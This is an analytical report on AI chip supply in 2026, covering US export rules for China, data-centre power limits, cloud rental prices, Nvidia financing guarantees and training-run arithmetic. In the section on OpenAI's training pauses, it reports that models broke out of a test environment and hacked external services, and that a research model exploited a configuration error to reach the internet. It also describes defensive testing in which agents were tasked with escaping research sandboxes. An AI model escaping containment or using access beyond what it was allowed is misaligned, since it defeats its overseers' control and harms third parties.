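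Congress dropped the priority rule, but the government soon wrote a version of the same test into its export policy. President Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The terms are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule that took effect on 15 January. The bureau, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, had presumed that it would refuse such licences. It now reviews them case by case if the exporter certifies, with supporting data, that:

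- the exports won't delay any existing or new order from a US customer for any of the exporter's advanced chips for use in the United States, "taking into account normal lead times";
- the exporter won't divert foundry capacity anywhere in the world that would otherwise make similar or more advanced chips for US users;
- exports of the model to China and Macau won't exceed 50% of the amount shipped for use in the United States.

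The rule also requires checks on the customer and testing by an independent American laboratory. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains that a separate proclamation put a 25% tariff on advanced AI chips imported for customers outside the US supply chain. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the chips had to pass through the United States to reach China, so the tariff made each sale less attractive to the seller, the buyer or both.

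The 50% cap is easier to check than the other two conditions, but it is a poor measure of displacement. In its introduction, the Bureau of Industry and Security describes the cap in terms of product shipped. The legal text uses total processing performance, a measure of computing speed, and counts US shipments from the model's commercial launch to the date of the application. For one model with unchanged specifications, counting chips and counting performance give the same ratio. The starting date matters more than the unit. If US customers had bought a million chips of one model over several years and then moved on to a newer one, the cap would still allow 500,000 to go to China. All of those chips could delay American orders if the newer model needed the same memory, or none could if the older model used parts that nobody else wanted.

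### What could prove the certification

A certification that exports cause no delay is a claim about what would have happened without them. To disprove it for a particular shipment, an investigator would need to find an American order that arrived later than normal, and show that the parts or factory time used for the exported chips could have been used to fill it sooner. That would require comparing order dates, promised and actual delivery dates, parts lists and production schedules, which Nvidia and its suppliers have. The Bureau of Industry and Security could ask for these records, since it gives itself the power to confirm the relevant details by "any methods it deems appropriate".

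Kress's statements that demand exceeds supply show that customers are waiting, which makes a claim of no delay harder to believe, but they don't show that H200 exports caused the wait. The H200 is two generations behind Rubin, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, and older chips may use factory lines that can't make the newest ones.

Memory is a more likely source of conflict. It was the tightest constraint for most of 2026, but the rule's second condition covers foundry capacity and doesn't mention memory. An exporter could use up scarce HBM without disrupting foundry production. The first condition would cover that, since it applies to a delay from any cause, but an investigator who looked only at TSMC's schedule would miss it.

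The wording leaves other gaps. If long waits have become normal, an American customer who waits a year may not count as delayed. An exporter that applies for a licence after the chips are finished can truthfully say that shipping them diverts no production. Any diversion happened months earlier, when it ordered the wafers and memory hoping to get a licence.

An exporter would have good evidence in its favour if its records showed that it had first offered the same chips to American customers, at the same price and delivery date, and found no takers. This would show that nobody in the United States wanted those chips on those terms, though the parts might still have had a better use. A right of first claim like the one in the GAIN AI Act would have routinely produced such records, whereas the January rule relies on the exporter's own account of what its customers would have received.

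Comparing American waiting times before and after Nvidia stopped shipping licensed H200s to China in November 2026 would not show whether those exports had delayed American orders. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the previous quarter, about 2% of its data centre revenue. If every one of those chips had delayed an American order, redirecting the same share of output would shorten a six-month wait by about four days. Changes in memory supply and the introduction of Rubin would hide an effect that small.

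### From licences to bans

The US government approved far more chips for China than Chinese companies seem to have received. It approved shipments of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked for, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. It isn't clear how many of the 879,000 reached China.

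Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports of H200s, and about 600,000 of the chips were in storage in Hong Kong in November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. Several large Chinese internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the stored chips had about as much computing power as SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025.

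Those 600,000 chips contain as much memory as about 294,000 of Nvidia's newer B300s. If memory makers could have supplied that memory in the form the B300 needs, Nvidia may have delayed other customers' orders to make chips that nobody was using. In that case American buyers lost chips without Chinese buyers gaining any, a possibility that neither side of the GAIN AI Act dispute had emphasised. If the memory had no other buyer when Nvidia ordered it, the stockpile took no chips from American customers.

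Kress gave no reason for ending the shipments, so the halt isn't evidence that Nvidia needed the capacity for American buyers. The halt came a day after the Commerce Department's new rule on foreign data centres. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under US arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries.

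Later that month, Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made a different argument for selling to China. He told senators that a ban on all chip sales would push the country to expand its own chip industry (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026). If he is right, Nvidia's exports displace some chips that Chinese companies would otherwise have made and bought. Blocking an export would then free a chip for an American buyer and also, after some years, add Chinese production. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January that the sales themselves would boost China's chip industry. Beijing's restrictions on the H200 suggest that it thinks imports compete with domestic chips. This fits Huang's argument better on this point, but it doesn't settle whether the sales are good policy.

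At the hearing on 3 December, Huang said that the highest-end chips should go to US companies. Banks reminded him that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting a bill to give those companies priority, and that he had called it "detrimental" to the United States. Huang said he didn't recall the comment and didn't know the details of the bill.

Banks's new bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Eastland reports that by 4 December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence package, along with a bill to track exported chips and another to restrict chipmaking equipment. Congress had not yet passed the package. Unlike the GAIN AI Act and the January rule, its ban would apply whether or not an American customer was waiting, so nobody would have to establish which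 buyer an export displaced.

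## Power, buildings and decisions that can hold up delivered chips

A delivered chip computes nothing until it is in a finished building with electricity, cooling and network cables. A developer that receives its extra rack may therefore have nowhere to run it yet. The missing item is usually power, and for a single site the limit is

*usable chips = the smaller of (chips owned) and (power available / power per chip)*

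Suppose a site has 100 megawatts and each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, cooling and network. The site can run about 71,000 chips, or 992 full racks of 72. If the owner has only 60,000 chips, the next one can run as soon as someone installs it. If the site is full, the next chip adds no computing capacity, while one more megawatt would let about 714 waiting chips run.

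Sites tend to gain power in large steps. Suppose the owner has 80,000 chips in March, about 9,000 more than the site can run, and a second 100-megawatt connection is due in June. Another chip delivered in March would sit idle until June, so it would be no more useful than one delivered in June. Once the second connection is running, the site can run about 143,000 chips, and an extra chip adds a full chip's work.

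During a chip shortage, buying a rack early for a site with no spare power can reduce the number of chips in use. If the rack would otherwise have gone to a buyer with spare power, 72 fewer chips are in use worldwide until the site's new power connection is ready.

### Microsoft's missing buildings

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, described this problem on the BG2 podcast in late 2025. The host asked whether he agreed with Jensen Huang that there was no chance of a glut of computing capacity in the next two to three years. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity* quotes his answer. Nadella said the biggest issue was power, and finishing buildings fast enough close to a supply of it. Otherwise, a company might have chips in its inventory that it couldn't plug in, and "that is my problem today". He lacked "warm shells", buildings that already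 have the power and water to start work.

Nadella was speaking about one company at one moment. He didn't say how many chips were idle, where they were or how long they had waited. He was also answering a question about overbuilding, and Microsoft has an interest in the answer because it spends so much on data centres.

Microsoft (2025) gave investors a similar account on its results call of 29 October. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, said the company had been short of space or power over the past few years, rather than of GPUs and CPUs (general-purpose processors). She expected capacity to stay tight until at least the end of June 2026. But in the same answer she said Microsoft was now shifting its spending towards GPUs and CPUs, so the shortage of space was partly in the past.

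### What was scarce in 2026

By the next summer, chips were scarce across the industry. Nvidia couldn't meet demand, and memory was the main bottleneck. Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that demand exceeded supply in "a relatively extreme moment", and Hood pointed to spot-market prices as a sign of it. Her statement doesn't show which input Microsoft itself lacked, because a shortage of either chips or buildings would leave customers unable to rent machines.

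Other figures suggest that Microsoft's shortage of buildings had eased. It added 88 data centres in the year to June 2026, and a gigawatt of capacity in the last quarter of that year. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, a gigawatt could run about 714,000 chips, though part of Microsoft's capacity serves ordinary computing. *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending* (Martin, 2026) reports another 24 data centres in the quarter to September.

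Over the year, Microsoft had also cut the time between a GPU's arrival and its first use by nearly half in its largest regions. This would have been hard to do if many chips had still been waiting for a building. But Microsoft could also have shortened the wait by taking delivery of chips later, when the buildings were almost ready. Hood said that chips have shorter lead times than buildings and that the company can buy chips late. This fits Epoch AI's estimates of lead times. A company that times its orders this way has no idle chips even if power alone limits its growth, so a lack of idle chips isn't evidence that power is plentiful.

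Short-lived assets, mainly GPUs and CPUs, took about half of Microsoft's capital expenditure in the quarter to September 2025 and two thirds in the quarter to June 2026. Their share rose to about three quarters in the quarter to September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft beats expectations fuelled by Azure cloud business* (2026). A company that had finished its buildings and was filling them with chips would produce this pattern.

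Most of the first increase, however, came from a fall in finance leases, which are mainly for large data centre sites and count as capital expenditure. They fell from $11.1 billion to $5.6 billion between the first two of those quarters. Without them, the short-lived share rose only from about 73% to about 77%. From July 2026, Microsoft also assumed a longer life for its buildings in its accounts, which takes more of its future leases out of capital expenditure. Higher component prices push the share up too, even when the number of chips stays the same. Total spending on short-lived assets is more informative. It roughly doubled in a year, from about $17 billion to $34 billion a quarter, and Microsoft would be unlikely to spend that much on equipment it had nowhere to put.

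Most likely, chips limited the industry's total computing capacity in 2026 while power or buildings still limited particular sites. At Microsoft, chips had probably become more of a constraint relative to power and buildings since Nadella's remark. There is less evidence about other cloud companies, and their experience may differ from Microsoft's.

Both limits can apply within one company. Suppose it has two 100-megawatt sites, each with power for about 71,400 chips. The first has 80,000 chips and the second has 50,000. Only about 121,000 chips can run until the company moves the surplus from the first site to the second. An extra chip adds nothing at the first site and a full chip's work at the second. A forecaster who knows only the company's totals, 130,000 chips and power for about 143,000, would miss both the idle chips and the difference between the sites.

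Hobbyists and companies that rent GPU-hours seldom have to think about these delays. A gaming card can run on household power, and cloud providers rent out machines that are already plugged in.

### Ways round a power limit

The minimum rule treats all chips as alike, but a full site can still gain from a new chip that does more computation per watt than an old one. Suppose, for illustration, that the new chip does 2.5 times the work of an old one and needs 2 kilowatts instead of 1.4. The owner has to unplug 2/1.4, or about 1.43, old chips to make room for it, so

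*net gain = 2.5 − 1.43 = 1.07 old chips' worth of work*

A purchase that would be worth zero under the minimum rule is then worth slightly more than one old chip. The unplugged chips may also be usable at a site with spare power. The swap requires a building that can power and cool the new equipment, which may rule out some older sites.

Microsoft replaces its chips in stages. Nadella said in October 2025 that the company buys chips every year and keeps modernising, rather than filling all its gigawatts with one generation of Nvidia chips. In July 2026 he claimed that Microsoft's own models got 40% better performance per watt on Maia 200, a chip the company designed, but he gave no baseline. Where power is the limit, an improvement of that size would allow 40% more work from the same electricity.

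Software can have a similar effect. Microsoft said in October 2025 that it had raised the output of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 by more than 30% per GPU in one quarter. For that work, this was like adding 30% more chips without any more power, far more than any single purchase could add.

An owner with no room for a chip can also store or sell it. A stored chip is delayed rather than lost, but it ages in the meantime. A buyer with spare power will put the chip to work straight away, probably for another developer's benefit, but may then order one fewer from Nvidia.

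A stockpile could even lead its owner to build faster, because idle chips lose value. SemiAnalysis's price estimate for a rack works out to about $45,000 per chip. If chips lose a fifth of their value each year, 9,000 of them in storage lose about $6.8 million a month. Their owner might pay a lot to get power a month sooner, and builders can sometimes speed up. xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, according to Epoch AI. One more stored chip adds only $750 to the monthly loss, but the threshold argument applies here too, because that chip could tip a decision to hire more contractors or bring in generators. But a company that buys its chips late, as Microsoft says it can, will rarely have a stockpile large enough to affect its building plans.

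### When a developer stops a run

A developer can also decide to stop a run even when the chips are installed and have power. OpenAI did this more than once in 2026, each time for safety reasons.

*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Fortune, 2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on work that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each workload before letting it resume. On 7 August, according to *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026), OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model in development, had critical hacking abilities. It said it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place.

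OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the main pauses were in reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company had held back larger RL runs for future versions of Astra, and gives the date the large frontier run restarted.

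A separate pause began around 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. That date is based on OpenAI's description of the pause's length and scope, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

| What OpenAI stopped | When it stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| RL training on its latest models intended for release | After the July incident | Two weeks later |
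| Its largest planned frontier RL run | Still on hold on 18 August | 28 August |
| RL training and internal use of its frontier models | About 20 September | 1 October |

These pauses didn't stop all of OpenAI's research. In August it continued smaller training runs and evaluations. Some Astra work met the new security rules, while a "significant number" of other Astra workloads waited. On 1 September, after the largest run had restarted, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

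OpenAI ended its September pause after a security overhaul. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI barred internet access and had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training. It disclosed the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after it happened, so an outsider who counted OpenAI's chips in early October could easily have been wrong about whether it was using them for training.

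While such a pause lasts, an extra chip can't advance the paused run unless the tests needed to restart it are short of chips. OpenAI said that meeting its new standards had taken substantial engineering work and had delayed frontier research, and more chips wouldn't have replaced that work. In August, OpenAI was using smaller runs and evaluations to gather evidence that it could safely go ahead with its largest run. An extra chip could have brought the restart slightly closer if those tests had been short of chips, but with the largest run on hold, OpenAI probably had enough.

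The extra chip may still shorten the run after the restart. Suppose a run needs 50 days on 100,000 chips, so one more chip would save about 43 seconds. An 11-day pause just before the start delays the finish by 11 days with or without the extra chip. The chip still saves its 43 seconds if it is installed by the time the run begins, whether it arrived on the first day of the pause or the last.

A pause can make a late delivery more useful. Without the pause, a chip arriving five days after the original start would miss a tenth of the run and save about 39 seconds. With the 11-day pause, the same chip arrives before the run begins and saves the full 43 seconds.

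Rivals can also continue while one developer pauses. While OpenAI's largest run was on hold, an extra rack could still have shortened another developer's run, and perhaps brought forward the first run of that size by any developer.

OpenAI's new safeguards continued to use computing power after training resumed. The company estimated in August that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers, though this varies widely between workloads. RL involves a lot of inference, because the model has to attempt each task before it can learn from the result. If a cluster of 100,000 chips ran only monitored inference and the monitoring itself, about 83,000 chips would be left for the run's own work, and each added chip would contribute about 0.83 of a chip to the run.

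## Rented cloud compute

A cloud provider can't store idle GPU-hours and sell them later, as a shop can with an unsold GPU. Renting a thousand GPU-hours therefore doesn't deplete a stock that someone has to refill, so a distributor's reorder rules don't apply. A thousand hours is also only about 2% of a GPU's working life, if it runs continuously for five years (about 43,800 hours).

### Who pays for an idle hour

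With an on-demand contract, the customer starts a machine whenever one is available and pays until it stops. The provider bears the cost of unrented hours and usually charges more per hour to cover it.

Providers also sell otherwise idle hours at a lower "spot" price, on condition that they can take the machine back at short notice. This recovers some of the cost of idle machines, but the provider still bears the risk that no one rents them. Customers have to save their work regularly because it may be interrupted.

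A customer that reserves machines pays for the whole agreed period, even if the machines sit idle. Amazon's AWS sells short reservations of a day to several weeks, which customers can book up to eight weeks ahead, according to ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* explains that the customer pays the reservation fee when it books, at a price that AWS regularly adjusts to supply and demand. Large developers sign multi-year reservations.

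### What one rental changes

Suppose the company rents its thousand GPU-hours on demand from a provider with 10,000 GPUs. If 1,000 of them are idle, the job runs on those. Nobody else gets less computing time and no factory makes another chip, but the total amount of computation in the world rises by a thousand GPU-hours.

If all 10,000 chips are busy, the company can only get hours that another customer would have used. The provider might make another customer wait, or raise its price until the customer least willing to pay drops out, as in the chip market. It might also interrupt a spot customer, who then finishes later and may have to repeat the work done since the last save. In each case, the total amount of computation stays about the same.

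Rentals can still lead to new chips later, because providers consider use and revenue when they decide whether to expand. Suppose this provider adds 1,000 GPUs after any quarter in which it sells more than 90% of its hours. A quarter has about 2,184 hours, so each expansion raises the threshold for the next one by about 1.97 million rented hours. If demand is equally likely to be anywhere between two thresholds, a thousand-hour rental has about a 1 in 1,970 chance of triggering an expansion, so its expected effect is about half a chip.

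But the half chip is only a temporary addition. If demand is growing, the provider would probably have crossed the threshold a quarter later anyway, so the rental only brings the 1,000 GPUs forward by three months. Half a chip supplies about 1,100 GPU-hours in three months, close to the number the company rented. The size of the batch cancels out, as it does for Kagan's butcher, but the result is measured in hours of capacity rather than whole chips.

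This example works best for a provider that can get more chips when it wants them. A provider whose chips are all in use can't see extra demand as higher use, so it learns about that demand only from prices, waiting lists and the requests it turns away. It may also already want every chip Nvidia will sell it, in which case one more rental gives it no reason to order more. Spot rentals are always weaker evidence for expansion, because a price that barely covers the electricity doesn't justify buying a machine.

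### Were the clouds full in 2026?

On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, Colette Kress said that Nvidia's chips were "fully utilized across every cloud we serve". Nvidia has an interest in saying so, and "utilized" could mean rented rather than busy. If a developer reserves a chip and doesn't use it, the provider has still rented it out and normally can't offer it to anyone else, so a newcomer can find the cloud full even though some of its chips are idle.

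Average utilisation is also an unreliable guide to how often a rental displaces another customer. A provider that always has 10% of its machines free can serve the company without displacing anybody. A provider that is full 80% of the time and half empty the rest of the time also averages 90% utilisation, but a rental at a random hour displaces another customer four times out of five.

*Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, reports that in July start-ups that wanted large clusters on short contracts often had to accept start dates far in the future, fewer GPUs than they needed, or a different model of chip. Only a few neoclouds, the specialist AI cloud providers such as CoreWeave and Nebius, still offered one-year rentals, and some of those required full payment in advance. SemiAnalysis sells a rental price index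 and advises lenders, so it has a stake in this market. A long wait for a large cluster doesn't show that single GPUs are unavailable, since a provider with 900 free GPUs can't fill a request for 1,000 connected ones.

Rental prices rose, but the measured increase varies by source. *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, gives figures from the data company Silicon Data. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives figures from Silicon Data's rival Ornn Data that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published in October. Nebius's list prices come from Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026).

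| Measure | Period in 2026 | H100, per hour | B200, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Data | January to August | Just under $2 to nearly $3 | Just under $5 to $5.50–5.80 |
| Ornn Data | January to October | Up 35% | Up 120% |
| Nebius, on demand | From 1 October | $3.85 to $4.50 | $7.15 to $8.50 |

The two data companies disagree most about the B200, a newer chip. Its price may have jumped after August, but the difference is large enough to suggest the companies also track different deals. Reports of the same data also conflict. The Russian article *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) puts the rise in H100 rental prices since January at 54% rather than 35%. It probably mistook a comparison with the chip's expected depreciation for the rise over the year.

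The same article reports that H100 and B200 prices fell in the first quarter to about 23% below their January level and began to recover in April and May. So a customer was probably more likely to find an idle machine in February than in October.

Higher prices suggest that clouds didn't have many idle machines, because a provider with many idle H100s would have had a reason to undercut its rivals. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent in October than in January. But higher prices don't prove that clouds were full, since a provider can raise its price and still have some machines free.

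These prices are for new deals, and many customers still pay less under contracts they signed earlier. Kress said in November that customers renewing multiyear rentals of Hopper chips had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). AWS also raised some of its reservation prices by about 20% from 1 July, the Miami Herald (2026) reported.

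Microsoft was still short of capacity in the autumn. CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* reports that some capacity Microsoft expected from other companies between July and September arrived late. This is evidence that Microsoft had fewer machines than planned, but it doesn't show that the machines it had were all in use.

This evidence suggests that renting a thousand GPU-hours in late 2026 mostly displaced other users. That may change when supply catches up with demand. Nikesh Arora, chief executive of the security company Palo Alto Networks, predicted in August that in two years neoclouds would cost less to buy than the valuations at which they were then raising money, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, IREN Stocks Jump Overnight On Nvidia’s Blowout Q2* (2026).

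### Reservations that pay for construction

A thousand GPU-hours cost $4,500 at Nebius's new H100 price, and no bank would finance a data centre based on a sale that small. If a developer commits to paying for a whole cluster for five years, the provider can borrow against that commitment before it buys the chips.

According to Nishball and colleagues, a new provider needs a long "take-or-pay" contract, under which the customer pays even for capacity it doesn't use. Such a contract can satisfy lenders, who want a customer with good credit; investors, who want both a customer and a lender; and data centre owners, who want to know that the rent is secure. Lenders then typically finance 70 to 80% of the cost of the equipment.

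A customer with good credit can lower a cloud provider's borrowing costs. CoreWeave paid 5.9% interest on the fixed-rate part of an $8.5 billion loan that Meta supported, while its own unsecured five-year bonds yielded about 10%. In SemiAnalysis's model, raising a provider's borrowing cost from 5.62% to 10% cuts its pre-tax profit margin from 14.8% to 5.4%, so some clusters would be worth building only if a customer like Meta backed the loan.

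Sharon AI, an Australian neocloud, signed a five-year contract worth $1.32 billion with an AI lab it hasn't named. It expects revenue to start in the first half of 2027, according to NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026). The contract is worth about 290,000 of the company's $4,500 rentals. A commitment of that size can be enough for a provider to go ahead with a new cluster, whereas a small rental can have that effect only if demand is already just below the threshold for building one.

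A large reservation doesn't always add a data centre. In a market this tight, another developer might have taken the same capacity, so the contract may have changed only who uses the cluster. Another developer is less likely to take the capacity when few customers have good credit. Nishball and colleagues expect AI debt to exceed $7 trillion by 2029, far more than the largest cloud companies could guarantee. While chips are short, even a newly financed data centre has to be filled with chips that other buyers wanted.

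Small customers can also finance construction if they pay early enough. Some neoclouds can charge enough upfront to cover the whole cost of a cluster, so a start-up that pays in advance may do more to get machines built than a larger customer that pays by the hour.

### Nvidia's revenue guarantees

In July 2026 Nvidia began to guarantee neoclouds a minimum revenue on part of a facility, typically for six years, in place of a large customer's commitment. In return, it takes a share of the rental revenue above that minimum. These agreements came to $36 billion in July and $32 billion in October, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But ‘Disciplined’*. The $32 billion commitment depends on the providers finding finance and getting their equipment running.

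Nvidia hasn't published the terms, but Nishball and colleagues work through an example. A neocloud rents out a GPU at $6.75 an hour in the first year, and Nvidia guarantees $3.68. Of the remaining $3.07, Nvidia takes 40%, or $1.23, and the neocloud keeps $1.84. If nobody rents the GPU, Nvidia pays the $3.68 itself. Assuming that the two companies settle up for each GPU-hour, the neocloud receives:

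| | GPU rented | GPU not rented | Gain from the rental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a guarantee | $6.75 | $0 | $6.75 |
| With the guarantee | $5.52 | $3.68 | $1.84 |

The guarantee cuts the neocloud's gain from finding a customer by $4.91, or 73%. That amount goes to Nvidia, which receives $1.23 and avoids paying $3.68. If the guarantee covers a year's total revenue instead, one more rental adds nothing to the neocloud's income if the year's revenue is still below the guaranteed minimum, but the neocloud keeps 60% of the rental, or $4.05, if revenue is already above it.

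The guarantee also makes the decision to build depend less on customers. Banks decide how much to lend by assuming that Nvidia will have to pay, and they usually want the guaranteed income to be at least 1.3 times the loan payments. The neocloud can therefore borrow and build before it has found customers, and a thousand hours more or less of use won't change the loan. Use still matters for the next project, but now partly because it affects whether Nvidia will guarantee that project. Nvidia makes that decision for sites costing billions, so a small rental is even less likely to affect it.

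Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* points out that Nvidia could use empty guaranteed machines for its own work. A customer who then rents one would take it from Nvidia's engineers, even if the provider had no other customer.

These guarantees probably cover only a small part of the market. The guaranteed price in the example averages $2.36 an hour over six years. At that price, $32 billion would pay for about 260,000 GPUs. Nvidia expects neoclouds to have 8 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026, enough for about 5.7 million chips at 1.4 kilowatts each. The guarantees may cover even fewer than 260,000 GPUs, because Nishball and colleagues think most neoclouds will negotiate a higher price.

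The programme may not grow quickly. The Wall Street Journal reported in the summer that Nvidia had put some of the deals on hold, which Nvidia denied. In November, Kress said that Nvidia would be more selective and prioritise land, power and buildings (Observer, *Nvidia’s Colette Kress Signals the End of No-Strings A.I. Financing*, 2026). Nvidia's support also doesn't solve every financing problem. Firmus, one of the first neoclouds in the programme, failed to float on the stock market. Dina's *Huang* (2026) cites a report that Nvidia was in talks to back it afterwards.

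### Moving small rentals to a frontier run

If small users rented less, a frontier developer couldn't simply add their machines to its largest training run. The chips in such a run exchange results constantly, so they need very fast connections, which machines scattered across several cities usually don't have. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s to train GPT-4.5. When Epoch AI wrote about lead times, AWS let customers reserve up to 512 GPUs for an initial two weeks, and Google Cloud up to 1,024 TPUs. Those limits may have risen since, but rentals of roughly that size are enough for a run of only about 10²⁴ FLOP, and Grok 4's training run was some 500 times larger.

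Contracts are another obstacle. On-demand machines become available when the current customer stops using them, but a developer may have to wait weeks for a short reservation to end and years for a long one. Nvidia reportedly told some neoclouds in its guarantee programme to rent only to customers it approved, and preferred several smaller AI companies to one large tenant. Where those terms apply, a frontier developer may be unable to take over a site even if the site's network is good enough.

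Providers can reallocate capacity more easily before they install it. A provider planning a new site can build one large cluster for a developer or many small ones for other customers, and strong demand from small users makes the small clusters more attractive. Small rentals could therefore take chips from a frontier run planned for a later year, even if they couldn't take any from this year's run.

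Existing machines can also help a frontier run indirectly. Answering users' questions and running small experiments need far fewer connected chips than the run does. A developer could move that work to rented machines and give the run some of the chips this frees in its main cluster, if they are in the right place and the developer chooses to do so. Even if each hour of rented computing freed a full hour for the run, the company's thousand GPU-hours would equal 36 seconds of a run on 100,000 similar chips.

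## When one more chip moves a training run

Once a developer has installed a chip and assigned it to a training run, the chip's effect on the finish date depends on how much work the run involves and how many other chips share it. If the developer has fixed the number of operations in advance, the length of the run is

*T = C / (N × F × u)*

where *C* is the total number of operations, *N* the number of chips, *F* the peak speed of each chip and *u* the fraction of that speed the chips achieve in practice.

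An illustrative run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about the size of Grok 4's, uses 100,000 chips. Each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieves 40% of it. The cluster does 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and finishes in 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days. One more chip shortens the run by about *T*/*N* (the run time divided by the number of chips), which is 125 seconds.

The achieved fraction *u* varies widely. In a test at Meta, about 98,000 H100s each did 450 trillion operations per second, about 45% of their peak (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*). Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35% for the main stage of training on H800s, which have the same peak speed as H100s but slower connections. For reinforcement learning, in which the model spends much of its time producing answers, they assume 5 to 20%.

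Engineers can also raise *u* during a run. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two runs on 9,600 GPUs in which code updates raised *u* to 1.25 and 1.58 times its starting value. In the illustrative run, raising *u* from 40% to 41% would save three and a half days, the same as adding 2,500 chips.

### Why the saving comes in steps

The formula works for any number of chips, but developers add chips in groups. An H100 server usually holds eight chips and a Blackwell rack holds 72. A training run divides its work among larger groups. Training a frontier model takes far more memory than one chip has, so many chips together hold each copy of the model. Several copies train side by side on different parts of the text. After each step, which takes about 20 seconds at Meta, the run combines their results and updates every copy in the same way.

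Suppose each copy of the model needs 1,000 chips, so the example cluster holds 100 copies. The first 999 extra chips save no time because they are too few to hold another copy. The 1,000th completes the 101st copy and shortens the run by about 34 hours.

An outsider who doesn't know how many chips the developer has left over can still use the formula's answer. A 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 34 hours saves about 124 seconds on average, by the same threshold arithmetic as for Kagan's butcher. But the developer does know, and will normally order enough chips to complete its copies, plus some spares. One chip on top of that order is very unlikely to complete another copy.

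The size of a copy depends on the model and the chips. Wan and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter model in copies of 64 GPUs and a 256-billion-parameter model in copies of 128. Meta's test used a model with several trillion parameters and 12 copies of 8,192 GPUs each. At the speed Meta achieved, those 12 copies would finish the illustrative run in about 131 days. A 13th copy would save ten days, but it couldn't run until all 1,024 of its eight-GPU servers were available.

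Smaller copies would make the steps smaller and reduce the loss when one copy fails. But each copy has to hold the whole model, so each chip in a smaller copy must store a larger part of it. Salpekar and colleagues settled on 10 to 20 copies as a compromise. A developer with leftover chips can also change the size of its copies before the run starts, although a less convenient size may slow every chip.

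Google's machines have a similar step. Google builds its TPU supercomputers from "cubes" of 64 chips (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026, *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*). The Ironwood model has 144 cubes, and a popular job size is 32 cubes. Four such jobs use 128 cubes and leave 16 as spares, so one more cube would only add to the spares.

### Failures and spare machines

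Large clusters need spares because their hardware often fails. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s in 2024, hardware failed about once every 2.78 hours, according to Wan and colleagues, or about 466 times in 54 days. In most large runs, all the chips work in step, so one failure stops every chip until the system replaces the faulty machine and restarts from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state.

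Failure rates seem to have fallen since then. A more recent Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, roughly half Llama 3's rate if each server held eight GPUs. It lost only 3 to 5% of its time. Faults in the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory caused 23% of the interruptions, faults in their computing units caused 7%, and software bugs, which a spare chip can't fix, caused another 7%.

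Failures waste more training time in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that one would happen every 18 minutes and that restarting would take up to 10 minutes, leaving the chips training only 44% of the time. But the failure rate of the 32,000-GPU job would imply about 50 minutes between failures at the larger scale. A new cluster may well break down more often. If 50 minutes is closer to the truth, though, the chips would train 80% of the time even with 10-minute restarts.

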